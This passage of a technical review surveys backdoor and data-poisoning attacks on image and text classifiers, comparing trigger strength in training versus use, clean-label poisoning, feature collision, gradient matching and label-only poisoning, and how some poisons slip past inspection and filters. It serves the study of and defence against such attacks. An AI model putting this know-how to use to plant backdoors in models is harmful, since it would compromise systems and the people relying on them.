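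| 0.3 | 88.95 | 99.82 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.4 | 64.81 | 99.48 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.6 | 11.12 | 91.26 | 99.90 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.8 | 10.36 | 53.78 | 99.28 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| 1.0 | 9.90 | 15.68 | 84.39 | 99.53 | 99.98 |

An ordinary study would report only the cells where the trigger has the same opacity in training and in use. At opacities of 0.4 and above, those cells all exceed 99%, so they don't show how differently the models behave in the other cells.

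The model trained on a square with opacity 0.4 assigned every test image with a fully opaque square to the target class, but the model trained on the opaque square assigned only 15.68% of images with the fainter square to that class. These percentages include images that already belong to the target class, so a failed attack scores about 10%, and 15.68% corresponds to roughly 6% of the images outside the class.

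The same two opacities gave similar results on the other datasets. When the trigger was trained at 0.4 and tested at 1.0, the attack succeeded at least 99.99% of the time on all of them. When it was trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.4, the success rate was 11.24% on MNIST, 25.33% on the traffic signs and 30.24% on CelebA, where failed attacks also score about that much.

Each row shows the results for an attacker who has already planted the backdoor and can now change only the trigger. Success rises with test strength. Each column compares training triggers for a given test-time trigger, and success rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. At a test opacity of 0.4, it rises from 19.51% for the model trained at 0.2 to 99.82% for the one trained at 0.3, then drops to 15.68% for the one trained at 1.0.

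Lin and colleagues place the peak roughly where the strengths match, but argue that an exact match is not always best. Their grids support this, though the gain from a mismatch is often tiny. With a test opacity of 0.4, training at 0.3 beat an exact match by a third of a percentage point. For a wave with a test amplitude of 20, the best training amplitude was 14, which gave 98.12% against 96.52% for a match. The gain is large only when the test-time trigger is too faint for a model to learn from. With a test opacity of 0.2, a matched training trigger gave 13.29%, while a slightly stronger one gave 88.95%.

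If an attacker can use a strong trigger at test time, weakening the training trigger usually does little to make the attack more successful. It does make the poisoned data look less suspicious, and Lin and colleagues also used mismatched strengths to evade several defences.

### Why the direction matters

The training data partly explains this. A model trained on opaque squares is shown only corners with no square and corners with a fully white one. Many rules separate these two cases, including rules that respond only when the corner is almost entirely white. The data contains no half-white squares with the target label, so the model isn't trained to respond to them.

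A model trained at an opacity of 0.4 has a harder task because it must respond to a faint square while ignoring corners that are naturally fairly bright. An opaque square usually provides more of whatever evidence the model uses to recognise the faint one. This argument is exact for a linear classifier but describes only a tendency in a deep network, because a rule that responds at 0.4 but not at 1.0 would fit the training data equally well.

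If the training trigger is too faint, the model learns no useful backdoor. The CIFAR-10 model trained at 0.2 opacity reached only 25.89% success with a fully opaque test trigger. At 0.2 opacity, a white trigger pixel raises a bright image pixel from 200 to only 211, which is well within the ordinary variation between photographs. In MNIST the corner is black, so even a faint square stands out. An MNIST model trained at 0.15 succeeded 83.5% of the time when tested at the same opacity and 93.8% with an opaque square, while one trained at 0.10 never exceeded 35.5%.

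The threshold also depends on how much of the data is poisoned. When Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 instead of 5%, training and testing at a trigger strength of 0.2 gave 70.66% in one set of results and 81.72% in another.

### The pattern across attacks

The next table compares a weaker and a stronger setting of each attack on CIFAR-10, chosen as examples from the full grids. Success rates are again in per cent. For Compress and BppAttack, lower setting values mean a stronger trigger.

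| Trigger | Weaker and stronger setting | Weak in both | Weak in training, strong in use | Strong in training, weak in use | Strong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, opacity | 0.4 and 1.0 | 99.48 | 100.00 | 15.68 | 99.98 |
| Bomb patch, width | 5 and 10 | 79.30 | 84.64 | 16.42 | 97.78 |
| Hello Kitty overlay, opacity | 0.1 and 0.3 | 89.85 | 99.98 | 10.19 | 99.89 |
| Wave, amplitude | 10 and 20 | 66.28 | 96.51 | 19.77 | 96.52 |
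| JPEG compression, quality | 70 and 10 | 93.44 | 88.67 | 23.39 | 93.08 |
| Warping, distortion | 0.8 and 2.0 | 96.72 | 99.99 | 45.69 | 99.83 |
| Colour reduction, depth | 2 and 0 | 98.88 | 99.66 | 10.72 | 99.99 |
| Kelvin photo filter, blend | 0.4 and 1.0 | 58.13 | 94.51 | 13.45 | 98.02 |

In every row, training with a weak trigger and attacking with a strong one works far better than the reverse. This is strong evidence for the asymmetry because the triggers are so different. Some change a few pixels, some change all of them, and warping moves parts of the picture instead of adding anything. How far the strength can fall before the attack fails varies a good deal. After training at the strongest colour reduction, using a trigger one step weaker cut the success rate from 99.99% to 24.10%.

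### When a stronger trigger fails

The clearest exceptions come from patches that are larger in use than in training. On CelebA, where images are 128 pixels wide, a model trained with an 8-pixel bomb responded to a 20-pixel bomb 72.69% of the time and to a 24-pixel one only 34.11% of the time. For a model trained with an 8-pixel flower, the rate fell at a smaller size, from 99.50% with a 10-pixel flower to 37.23% with a 12-pixel one.

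Lin and colleagues attribute this to overlap. Enlarging a patch moves its lines and edges, so a large patch may share few pixels with a small one. They tested this explanation by comparing a white ring with a fan-shaped flower. When a ring grows, its line moves outwards and the hole expands to cover the line's old position, while a larger fan is more likely to cover the smaller one. With triggers of 12 pixels in training and 24 in testing, the attack succeeded 34.84% of the time with the ring and 93.96% with the fan. This supports their account, although the fan's success rate at 24 pixels was only 42.41% after training at 8.

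The exception doesn't really contradict the argument about strength. A larger patch is stronger in that it alters more of the image, but it is also a different pattern in slightly different places, and Li and colleagues had already found that a small shift could disable a patch. This explanation fits the Pokémon patch less well, because on the same dataset that patch still worked 99.55% of the time when enlarged from 8 to 24 pixels.

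Compression was a different kind of exception, because the model often did not learn the backdoor at all. On the traffic signs, it learned a usable backdoor only when the training images had a JPEG quality of 30 or lower. On CelebA, training at a quality of 90, which leaves few visible marks, gave an attack success rate of 99.66% when the test images had the same quality. Lin and colleagues explain that MNIST and traffic-sign images have small files and low quality to begin with, so compression changes them little and the trigger is weak. The same JPEG quality can therefore produce triggers of different strength on different datasets.

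With warping triggers, the attack success rate rose and fell as the test strength increased. For a CelebA model trained at a distortion of 0.4, the rate was 98.89% at a test distortion of 0.6, 44.39% at 1.0, 85.42% at 1.6 and 64.03% at 2.0. Lin and colleagues link this to the periodic form of the distortion. In tests up to a distortion of 5, the success rate generally rose but dipped repeatedly.

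Some other cells break the pattern too, and Lin and colleagues do not discuss them individually:

- On CelebA, a model trained with the Lomo photo filter at a blend of 0.2 fell from 99.85% at that blend to 41.63% with the full filter. Models trained at 0.1 and 0.4 both stayed above 96% with the full filter.
- On CelebA, a model trained at a colour depth of 5 succeeded 99.99% of the time at a depth of 4 but only 38.90% at 0, the strongest setting.
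- On CIFAR-10, a network of a type called EfficientNet, trained on the white square at 0.2, fell from 99.28% at that opacity to 62.04% with an opaque square.

The white square stays in one place as its opacity rises, so overlap cannot explain the EfficientNet result. Lin and colleagues warn that training on weak triggers is unstable, and chance may account for some of these cases. The cases still matter to anyone relying on the general rule, because a backdoor that works at one strength can fail at a higher one.

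### Other networks and tasks

Lin and colleagues repeated the white-square experiment on CIFAR-10 with seven other networks and a poisoning rate of 10%. When the square had full opacity in training and an opacity of 0.4 in testing, the attack's success rate was between 18.67% and 43.36% on six networks. It was 98.37% on the seventh, SimpleViT, which is a vision transformer, a kind of network that cuts an image into tiles and processes them together. However, two other vision transformers in the test showed the usual asymmetry.

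After training with only opaque squares as triggers, SimpleViT still responded 70.24% of the time to squares at an opacity of 0.2. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its much larger size and conclude that the overall pattern does not depend on the architecture. One large network is not enough to show that size is the reason, and its results are an exception to the claim that strong training triggers keep a backdoor from responding to weaker ones.

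The object detection experiments used the two whole-image overlays to attack the detector YOLOv5. With the Hello Kitty overlay, the attack succeeded 91.88% of the time when the opacity was 0.1 in training and 0.3 in testing, but only 23.95% of the time when the two opacities were swapped. The noise overlay gave similar results.

Text needs a different definition of trigger strength because words have no opacity to vary. Language models represent each word as a vector. Lin and colleagues mixed the vector of a chosen trigger word, "first", in varying proportions with that of a word that, according to a language model, would be natural at the insertion point. They then inserted a real word whose vector was close to the mixture. Changing the strength therefore usually means inserting a different word, which is only loosely comparable to fading an image patch.

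The tests used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and news articles from AG News. Training at the weakest setting and testing at the strongest gave rates of 86.92%, 72.19% and 71.20% respectively. Training at the strongest and testing at the weakest gave 56.37%, 52.69% and 26.49%. The reviews fall into two classes and the articles into four, so these lower rates are close to what one would expect if the trigger did nothing. Training weak and testing strong clearly worked better than the reverse, but it is unclear whether the extra strength in testing helped. The IMDB model trained at the weakest setting did slightly better when tested at that setting, with 76.78%, than with the strongest trigger.

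Lin and colleagues also ran a small physical demonstration. They trained models on digital triggers, then photographed stickers at different sizes and distances in place of the patches, and translucent pink plastic sheets in place of the overlays. They report that the attacks succeeded when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the training trigger and failed when it was smaller or fainter, and that success was generally lower than with digital triggers. They show a few example pictures but no table of rates, so readers cannot tell how often a stronger physical trigger works, or how much extra strength would make up for the effects of a camera.

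### Mixing strengths in the training data

A training set can mix trigger strengths. Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, adding a white square at an opacity of 0.1 to half of the poisoned images and a more opaque one to the other half. They tested each model at ten opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and recorded the attack's lowest success rate.

For single opacities, Lin and colleagues report 10.61% as the best of these worst cases. Mixing opacities of 0.7 and 0.1 raised the worst case to 92.77%. In the abstract, they attribute the 92.77% to opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but the paper's table lists 66.98% for that mixture, the lowest of the seven. In a supplement describing their code, they correctly give the range for the mixtures as 66.98% to 92.77%.

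The baseline of 10.61% is also a little too low because it leaves out models trained at opacities of 0.2 and 0.3. The detailed grid shows that triggers this weak can create a backdoor at this poisoning rate, contrary to the reason given for leaving them out. The model trained at 0.2 had a worst case of 16.16%, and the one trained at 0.3 had an average of about 90%, above the paper's best single-opacity average of 84.67%. The mixtures still did better, with averages between 92.83% and 99.08%.

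It is surprising that the faint examples help at all, since a model trained only at an opacity of 0.1 never exceeded a 16.43% success rate at any test opacity. The strong examples may first lead the network to detect the square, and the faint ones may then train it to respond when the square is fainter. Mixing 0.1 with 0.2 reduced success instead. With an opaque test trigger, that model succeeded 40.13% of the time, against 97.22% for the model trained at 0.2 alone, presumably because its examples were already faint and half of them had become too faint to learn from.

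Lin and colleagues then varied size and opacity together. They trained one model on a mixture of large opaque patches, large faint patches and small opaque patches, and another only on large opaque ones. With a 3-pixel opaque patch, the attack succeeded 97.62% of the time on the model trained on the mixture, compared with 11.40% on the other. The attack on the mixed model was still less reliable at some strengths between those used in training. With a 10-pixel patch, it succeeded 45.26% of the time at an opacity of 0.2 but only 27.79% at 0.3, although the training data included both fainter and more opaque 10-pixel patches.

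### How exact the numbers are

The paper reports different figures for the same settings in different places. For the white square on CIFAR-10, with training at 1.0 and testing at 0.7, the figure is 91.62% in the abstract and the discussion of defences but 97.01% in the grid. With training at 0.4 and testing at 1.0, it is 100.00% in the grid but 96.54% in a table of defence results. The differing figures probably come from separate training runs.

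Success rates differ more between sets of results near the point where a trigger becomes learnable. In the grid, training and testing at an opacity of 0.3 gives a success rate of 98.72%. In another table, which reports defence results, the model trained at 0.3 has a success rate of 11.75%, and high rates begin only at 0.5. For ResNet-18 with 10% poisoning, training at 1.0 and testing at 0.5 gives 75.82% in one set of results and 51.25% in another.

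A starker case in the size-mixing experiment is the row that mixes 3-pixel patches with 3-pixel patches, which should amount to no mixing. That model recognised a 10-pixel patch 17.75% of the time, compared with 91.70% for the ordinary model trained on 3-pixel patches at the same poisoning rate.

The grids give one number per cell and no measure of spread, so differences of 20 points or more between neighbouring cells may be due to chance. The asymmetry is much less likely to be due to chance, because it recurs across dozens of grids and is often a difference of 80 points. Lin and colleagues released their code and data and estimate that one full grid takes about four hours to compute, so other researchers could measure the spread fairly easily.

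### What happens inside the network

To explain the asymmetry, Lin and colleagues looked at neuron activations, the numbers that units inside a network produce as they process an image. They used an existing method to find the neurons most involved in the backdoor in two models, one trained with a trigger opacity of 0.4 and the other with 1.0. Then they compared these neurons' activations on clean images with those on images whose trigger had an opacity of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0.

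The two sets of activations moved further apart as the test trigger became stronger, and they were also further apart in the model trained on the weaker trigger. Lin and colleagues conclude that a strong test-time trigger drives the backdoor neurons well beyond their normal range, while a weak one leaves them close to their values for a clean image. They report the same result after replacing ReLU, whose output can grow without limit, with the sigmoid, whose output levels off.

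They also plotted the activations in two dimensions. Images with a strong trigger formed a tight cluster, and images with a weaker one lay closer to the clean images. The description of this test is inconsistent about whether the trigger's opacity in training was 0.5 or 1.0.

These measurements show where the asymmetry appears, but not why training on a faint square produces neurons that separate triggered from clean images so much better. A weak trigger that fails to change a prediction should produce activations like those for a clean image, so finding that it does adds only a little. Lin and colleagues did not change the neurons' responses directly to test whether the success rate would change too. The account also does not explain why SimpleViT responds to weak triggers, or why some backdoors fail when the trigger gets stronger.

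### An earlier study in federated learning

Lin and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of differences in trigger strength between training and use. More than a year earlier, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (Shokri Kalisa, 2023), had reported the same asymmetry in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own private data and a server averages the results. In the thesis, one malicious participant controlled its own training process and could alter the model it sent back. This gave it more power than a poison-only attacker, though it had no control over the other participants.

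The main trigger was again a wave, with strengths up to 100. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Shokri Kalisa repeated each experiment at least five times.

After training with a trigger strength of 100, the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST still worked about 95% of the time at a test strength of 60, but no more than 10% of the time at 20 or 10. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the backdoor never worked at any of the lower strengths, while in another its success rate fell to about 60% at a test strength of 40. On CIFAR-100, the success rate was about 40% at a strength of 60 and zero at 20 and 10. On Tiny ImageNet, lower test strengths reduced success only slightly or made it unstable.

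In the other direction, models trained at trigger strengths of 10, 20 or 60 and tested at 100 reached about 100% on every dataset except CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, training at 60 gave 100%, training at 20 gave about 50%, and training at 10 produced no working backdoor. CIFAR-100 was also the hardest dataset to poison when the two strengths matched, with a rate of only 8% when both were 10. One sentence in the thesis reverses the direction of the asymmetry, but the experiments around it agree with the rest of the thesis.

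Shokri Kalisa also measured how long the backdoor lasted once the poisoning stopped and training continued on clean data. On Fashion-MNIST, a matched attack stayed above 50% for 125 rounds, while one trained with a weaker trigger than was used in testing lasted 173 rounds. A strong test-time trigger may still activate a backdoor that has partly faded, though this result comes from only one dataset.

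The thesis, like the later paper, explains the asymmetry through a small group of neurons that respond more as the trigger gets stronger. It expresses this as

A(wδ + b) < A(wΔ + b), when δ < Δ

where δ is the training strength, Δ the test strength, w a neuron's weight on the trigger, b a constant and A the function that gives the neuron's output. For a neuron that responds positively to the trigger, the inequality says only that a stronger trigger produces a larger output. It applies to one trained model with fixed weights, so it cannot explain why models trained at different strengths end up with different weights.

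Shokri Kalisa compared activations from 256 poisoned images in two cases. After training at trigger strength 80 and testing at 10, nearly all activations were small. After training at 10 and testing at 80, a separate small group had values between 40 and 60. Both strengths changed between the two cases, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. The activations came from the linear layer of ResNet-18, which in the standard design is the last layer and has one output per class. If the model used that design, the high group may simply be the scores for the target class, which would be high whenever the attack succeeded.

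### Later evidence

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) independently reproduced the rise and fall within a column. The experiment used ResNet-18, two of CIFAR-10's ten classes and a 2×2-pixel trigger in the corner. With the test strength fixed at 0.5, the success rate peaked and then declined as the training trigger got stronger. The results are averages over 25 runs, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain the pattern.

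That evidence comes from one network, one small trigger and an easy two-class problem. In 2026 Feng and colleagues still considered it unclear when a backdoor carries over to trigger changes beyond size and opacity.

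## Poisoned data with a weaker trigger than the one used later, or with none

Some attackers use a different trigger in training than at test time, because people are more likely to inspect training data than the inputs to a finished model. The poisoned data may contain a faint copy of the test-time trigger, one piece of it, or none of it.

### Faint copies under wrong labels

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which appeared in the same year as *BadNets*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) made the trigger weaker in training than in use. Their attacker is an insider who can slip a few images into a face-recognition system's training data but knows neither the model nor the other training images. The attacker blends a pattern over a whole photograph, at low opacity in the poisoned images and at higher opacity in the images later shown to the model.

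Chen and colleagues tested this on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, using a Hello Kitty drawing and a patch of random noise as triggers. At an opacity of 0.02, the drawing changes each pixel by at most about 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. They added 115 images with the drawing at this opacity to the training data, labeled as the target person. The attack succeeded 37% of the time with a test opacity of 0.1 and 83% of the time with 0.2. With 577 poisoned images, the rates rose to 93% and 99.9%. These rates count only predictions to which the network gave a probability above 0.85.

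The noise pattern needed a higher opacity in training than Hello Kitty but was harder to see. At 0.2, Hello Kitty looks like a watermark, while the noise is still difficult to notice. With 115 noise images at 0.2 in the training data, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the trigger was used at 0.2 and 97% when it was used at 0.5. These results agree with the asymmetry that Lin and colleagues later measured in full grids.

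The 115 poisoned images are only about 0.02% of the data, but that figure understates how much poisoning the attack requires. The average person in this dataset has roughly 470 images, so the poisoned ones would make up about a fifth of those under the target's name.

Chen and colleagues also pasted glasses onto faces, at 20% opacity in training and full opacity in use. Fifty-seven poisoned images gave a success rate above 90% with medium-sized purple sunglasses but only 7% with large black-framed glasses, perhaps because thin frames cover less of the face. With 577 poisoned images, every pair worked more than 90% of the time.

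To make real glasses work as a trigger in front of a camera, the attacker had to add photographs of people wearing the glasses as well as faint digital copies. Even then, the success rate with real sunglasses reached 100% for two of five people after 40 poisoned images, and stayed below 100% for the other three after 200. So these trials don't show that a faint digital trigger is enough to train a model to respond to a real object.

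The backdoors were also fairly selective. When Chen and colleagues tried other patterns and other glasses, which they called wrong keys, the success rate was 0%. The backdoors therefore responded to a much stronger version of their own trigger, but not to just any pattern. However, they chose the wrong keys themselves, and a deliberate search might have found one that worked.

Anyone who compares the faces with the names can still find this kind of poison, because the labels are wrong. But when Chen and colleagues tried a simple statistical filter, removing the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, it caught none of the images with faint glasses.

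### Faint copies under right labels

*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) used clean-label poisoning instead. The attacker knows nothing about the model. On the MNIST digits, the trigger was a gradual brightening from left to right, almost invisible on the dark background. Its strength is the brightness it adds at the right edge. The table gives the attack's success rates, in per cent, after training with a trigger of strength 30 in 30% of the target digit's images, or about 3% of the training set.

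| Target digit | Strength 30 in use | Strength 40 | Strength 60 | Strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 4 | 67 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 7 | 49 | 61 | 77 | 87 |
| 9 | 73 | 79 | 88 | 92 |

Strengthening the trigger raised the success rate every time, but it could not fully make up for too little poisoned data. With 20% of the 4s poisoned, the success rate was 23% when the trigger matched its strength in training and 44% at a strength of 80. The success rate fell rapidly when less than 20% of the 4s were poisoned.

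Barni and colleagues also tested their attack on 16 kinds of traffic sign, using a wave of light and dark as the trigger. Lin and colleagues later included this attack in their grids. With a danger sign as the target, the average success rate rose from 26% with the weakest trigger used in testing to 78% with the strongest. Those averages cover only the seven classes easiest to attack, so the rate across all classes must have been lower.

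The attacker can also poison too much. Barni and colleagues want the trigger to be sufficient but not necessary for the network to predict the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports that when every training image of a class carried the trigger, the model misclassified all clean test images of that class.

That paper's main idea, making poisoned images hard to recognise so that the model learns the trigger, also works with faint triggers. In one set of tests, the training trigger changed pixel values in all four corners by 16 steps, and the test-time trigger was the fully visible pattern. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the visible one worked essentially 100% of the time. The attack generally needed at least 300 poisoned images, which is 6% of the target class and 0.6% of the training set.

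This attacker needs to know more than the one in Barni and colleagues' tests. The main experiments assume that the attacker fully knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. A weaker attacker, who prepared the images with a different dataset and type of network, had less success but still did better than one who only stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images.

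Two other experiments in the paper help explain why a stronger trigger is useful with clean labels. In the first, the poisoned images had a high loss throughout training when the researchers removed the trigger, so the model did depend on it. In the second, the researchers added random noise to make images hard to recognise. A little noise helped the attack, but a lot hurt it. Their explanation is that a very noisy image has few features left, so even a weak link between the trigger and the target class is enough to classify it. An ordinary test image has clear features of another class, which a weak link doesn't overcome.

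More generally, the trigger in a clean-label attack needs less effect on the model in training than in use. In training, it appears on a picture of a bird labeled "bird", so it only has to add to the evidence from the bird itself. In use, it has to make the model classify a clear picture of a truck as a "bird", and a stronger trigger can supply the extra evidence needed. With dirty labels, the model has already had to learn in training to follow the trigger despite the object in the picture.

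An inspector who checks these images one by one will see correct labels and, at most, slightly odd pictures. Averaging the images in each class may reveal more. If 30% of the 3s are up to 30 steps brighter at the right edge, the average 3 is about 9 steps brighter there, which should stand out because the background is normally black. The corner trigger in the colour photographs is harder to detect by averaging. Changing 6% of a class by 16 steps moves the average by only about one step, and chance differences among 5,000 photographs could be about as large.

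### A trigger computed from the target class

The triggers so far were arbitrary patterns. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, instead computed a trigger from examples of the target class. They looked for one small change δ that makes all of these examples look even more typical to a substitute model f_sub:

minimise over δ: Σ L(f_sub(x_i + δ), t), with no pixel changed by more than ε

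Adding δ to a picture of a bird makes the substitute model more certain that the picture shows a bird. The attacker adds δ to a few correctly labelled pictures of birds in the training set and later adds it, at three times the strength, to pictures of other things.

The attacker needs examples of the target class and a general idea of the task, but no examples of the victim's other classes. The substitute model learns from public images of unrelated classes and then from the target examples. Zeng and colleagues report success rates of 97.4% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning 25 of 50,000 images, 99.9% on a set of celebrity faces after poisoning three, and 85.8% on Tiny ImageNet after poisoning 50 of 100,000.

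Their explanation is that an arbitrary pattern has to get its link to the target class entirely from the poisoned data, while δ resembles features that the class already has. A change computed to push pictures towards one class might also work on an unpoisoned model, as an adversarial example, in which case the attack might not be a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean network on CIFAR-10. If that figure is for the same trigger, nearly all of the attack's success comes from the 25 poisoned images.

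The main comparison uses the tripled trigger, so it doesn't separate the effect of tripling from the effect of the design. Zeng and colleagues left the trigger at its original strength in their physical tests, because an attacker can't control the exact pixel values that a camera records. They still describe the attack as working on physical objects.

Inspecting labels doesn't reveal this attack, and 25 slightly altered birds among 5,000 are easy to overlook. But the standard version of the trigger contains a lot of fine detail, which a check of the images' frequencies can detect. Zeng and colleagues evaded that check by restricting the trigger to smoother patterns.

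### One part of the trigger at a time

An attacker can also split the trigger across the poisoned training examples. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used a three-part trigger adapted from work on federated learning. Each poisoned training image carried one random part, while test images carried all three, which Khaddaj and colleagues say reinforces the signal.

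As a toy example, suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, and after training each part of the trigger adds 7 points for "dog". A picture with 10 points of evidence for "horse" is still classified as "horse" with one part on it. With all three parts, "dog" gets 21 points, so the network classifies the picture as "dog". Real networks don't simply add evidence, so a combination that never appeared in training could also have less effect than the sum of its parts.

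The paper gives little evidence of how much splitting the trigger helps. It covers eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10% and success rates from 16% to 99%, but doesn't identify which attacks used the three-part trigger. It also doesn't compare using all three parts at test time with using just one. The attacker only needs to alter some of the training images, which have wrong labels in some attacks and correct labels in others.

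Splitting makes inspection harder because each part appears in only about a third of the poisoned images, and no image shows the complete trigger. But Khaddaj and colleagues could still find the poisoned images because they affect the model in a similar way. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on random portions of the data and estimated how much each training image changed the predictions for the others. They looked for a group of images that strongly supported one another. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of the data (20% in one case) and retrained, the success rates of all eight attacks fell to between 0.8% and 3.6%.

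The method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more image with the trigger changes the model's output on similar images more than adding an image with any other feature would. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detection method needs some assumption like this, because nothing in principle separates a trigger from a natural feature. They created a working backdoor by pasting hats onto correctly labeled pictures of cats, which produced unusual but possible images.

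### Matching features instead of pixels

In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash kept the trigger out of the training data altogether. *UltraClean* (2023) describes their method as feature collision.

The last layer of a network receives only a vector of features φ(x), which the earlier layers compute from the image x. The attacker takes an image x from the target class and an image s from a source class, the class that the model should later misread. The attacker adds the trigger to s and searches for a new image z:

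minimise over z: ‖φ(z) − φ(T_test(s))‖², with no pixel of z differing from x by more than ε

To a person, z looks like x, and its label is correct. But its features, which are the last layer's input, are close to those of T_test(s), the source image with the trigger on it. If the distance between the two sets of features reaches zero, the triggers match in feature space, though not in pixels. Training the last layer on z with the target label then has the same effect as training it on T_test(s) with that label, which would be an ordinary dirty-label attack.

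This equivalence holds only if the victim keeps the same φ. Zeng and colleagues point out that the original tests covered only transfer learning, where the victim starts from a feature extractor the attacker knows. If the victim trains a network from scratch, φ changes, and the two images may end up far apart. The attack also works for only one source class at a time.

When Zeng and colleagues trained networks from scratch with at most 0.05% of the data poisoned, the hidden trigger succeeded 4.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, 2.5% on Tiny ImageNet and never on the celebrity faces. These tests were much harder than the original ones, since earlier studies had mostly poisoned 5% to 20% of the data.

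### Gradient matching

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, attacked networks that the victim trains from scratch. What this attacker wants is a set of poisoned images P that solves

minimise over P: Σ L(f_θ(P)(T_test(s_i)), t)

where θ(P) stands for the parameters that the victim gets by training on the clean data and P together. The victim's training objective still doesn't include T_test, but the attacker's objective does. Solving this problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to P, which is far too slow.

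Gradient matching replaces it with an easier problem. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Let g_attack be the gradient from images that show the trigger and have the target label. These images never enter the training set. Let g_poison be the gradient from the poisoned images, which have correct labels and no trigger. If the victim takes a step of size η along −g_poison, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

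−η (g_attack · g_poison)

The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. So the attacker makes small changes to the pixels of the poisoned images in order to minimise

1 − (g_attack · g_poison) / (‖g_attack‖ ‖g_poison‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

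Suppose a model has two parameters and g_attack is (3, 4). If g_poison is (4, 3), their dot product is 24 and both have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Training on the poison moves the model in nearly the direction the attacker wants. If g_poison is (4, −3), the dot product is 0, and training on the poison doesn't move the model in the attacker's direction.

The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. This makes sense because a correctly labelled image that the model already classifies well gives a much smaller gradient than a mislabelled image. Small changes to pixels could hardly make the lengths equal, but they can turn the smaller gradient in the right direction.

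The approximation holds for one step from one set of parameters. A real victim trains for thousands of steps from a starting point that the attacker doesn't know, so the attacker has to hope that images prepared on substitute models will work on the victim's. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attack requires either the victim's model or several substitutes trained on data from all classes. As with feature collision, the trigger works for one source class at a time.

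In their tests with very little poison, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 6% of the time on CIFAR-10, 4% on Tiny ImageNet and never on the celebrity faces. The same principle can work much better in other settings, as Dao and colleagues showed with real sunglasses.

Feature collision and gradient matching leave inspectors the least evidence, because the poisoned images have correct labels, don't contain the trigger, and differ from clean images only by slight changes to the pixels. With feature collision, it might help to run the images through the feature extractor used in the attack, since a poisoned image's features must be close to those of triggered images from another class and may therefore be far from those of other images with its own label. Even an inspector who found every poisoned image couldn't tell from looking at them what the trigger looks like.

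### Poisoning only the labels

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) changed only the labels, not the images, as a dishonest annotator could. Changing 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

Their method extends the idea behind gradient matching from single steps to longer stretches of training. They first recorded how a network's parameters changed as it trained on ordinary dirty-label poison with the trigger visible. Then they chose labels for the clean images that would move the parameters along a similar path. The attacker needs to know the training images, or very similar ones, and to train networks in advance.

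Changing the labels of two per cent of CIFAR-10's training pictures produces 1,000 wrong labels. Carefully checking labels against pictures can find them, but searching for unusual pixels won't, because the attack leaves the pictures unchanged. Real datasets also contain labelling mistakes, so finding wrong labels doesn't prove an attack.

Occasionally an attacker may not need to poison the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to pictures of other things makes a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify them as tennis balls. The training data already contains the trigger, but nobody put it there to create a backdoor.

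### Retests in 2026

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced a clean-label attack in *Checkerboard* and compared it with several of those above. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 20 training images, limited every attack to pixel changes of at most 10 steps, and tested each trigger at its training strength and at 1.5 times that strength. In another, they poisoned 500 images and ran the older attacks with the settings from their original papers. The table shows success rates in per cent.

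| Attack | 20 images, same strength | 20 images, 1.5 times the strength | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, Barni and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.4 | 92.5 |
| *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* | 0.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| *Narcissus*, Zeng and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50.1 |
| *Sleeper Agent* (one source class) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 61.3 |
| *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues | 95.7 | 99.8 | 100 |

Some of the failures with 20 images were predictable. Barni and colleagues had said that their attack weakens rapidly when less than a fifth of the class is poisoned, and 20 images are only 0.4% of the class. The label-consistent attack had needed about 300 images and a test-time trigger far more than 1.5 times as strong as the one used in training.

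The result for *Narcissus* is harder to explain, because Zeng and colleagues reported 97.4% with only 25 images. They allowed larger changes (16 steps), tripled the trigger at test time and used birds as the target class, while Yang and colleagues used aeroplanes. These differences may explain the gap in the 20-image test. They are a weaker explanation for why 500 images under the published settings gave only 50.1%, unless that test left out the tripling. Yang and colleagues also had an interest in showing that older attacks do poorly. Even so, the high rates reported for *Narcissus* seem to depend on details of the set-up. The comparison leaves out feature collision and label-only poisoning, so it doesn't show whether those results hold up.

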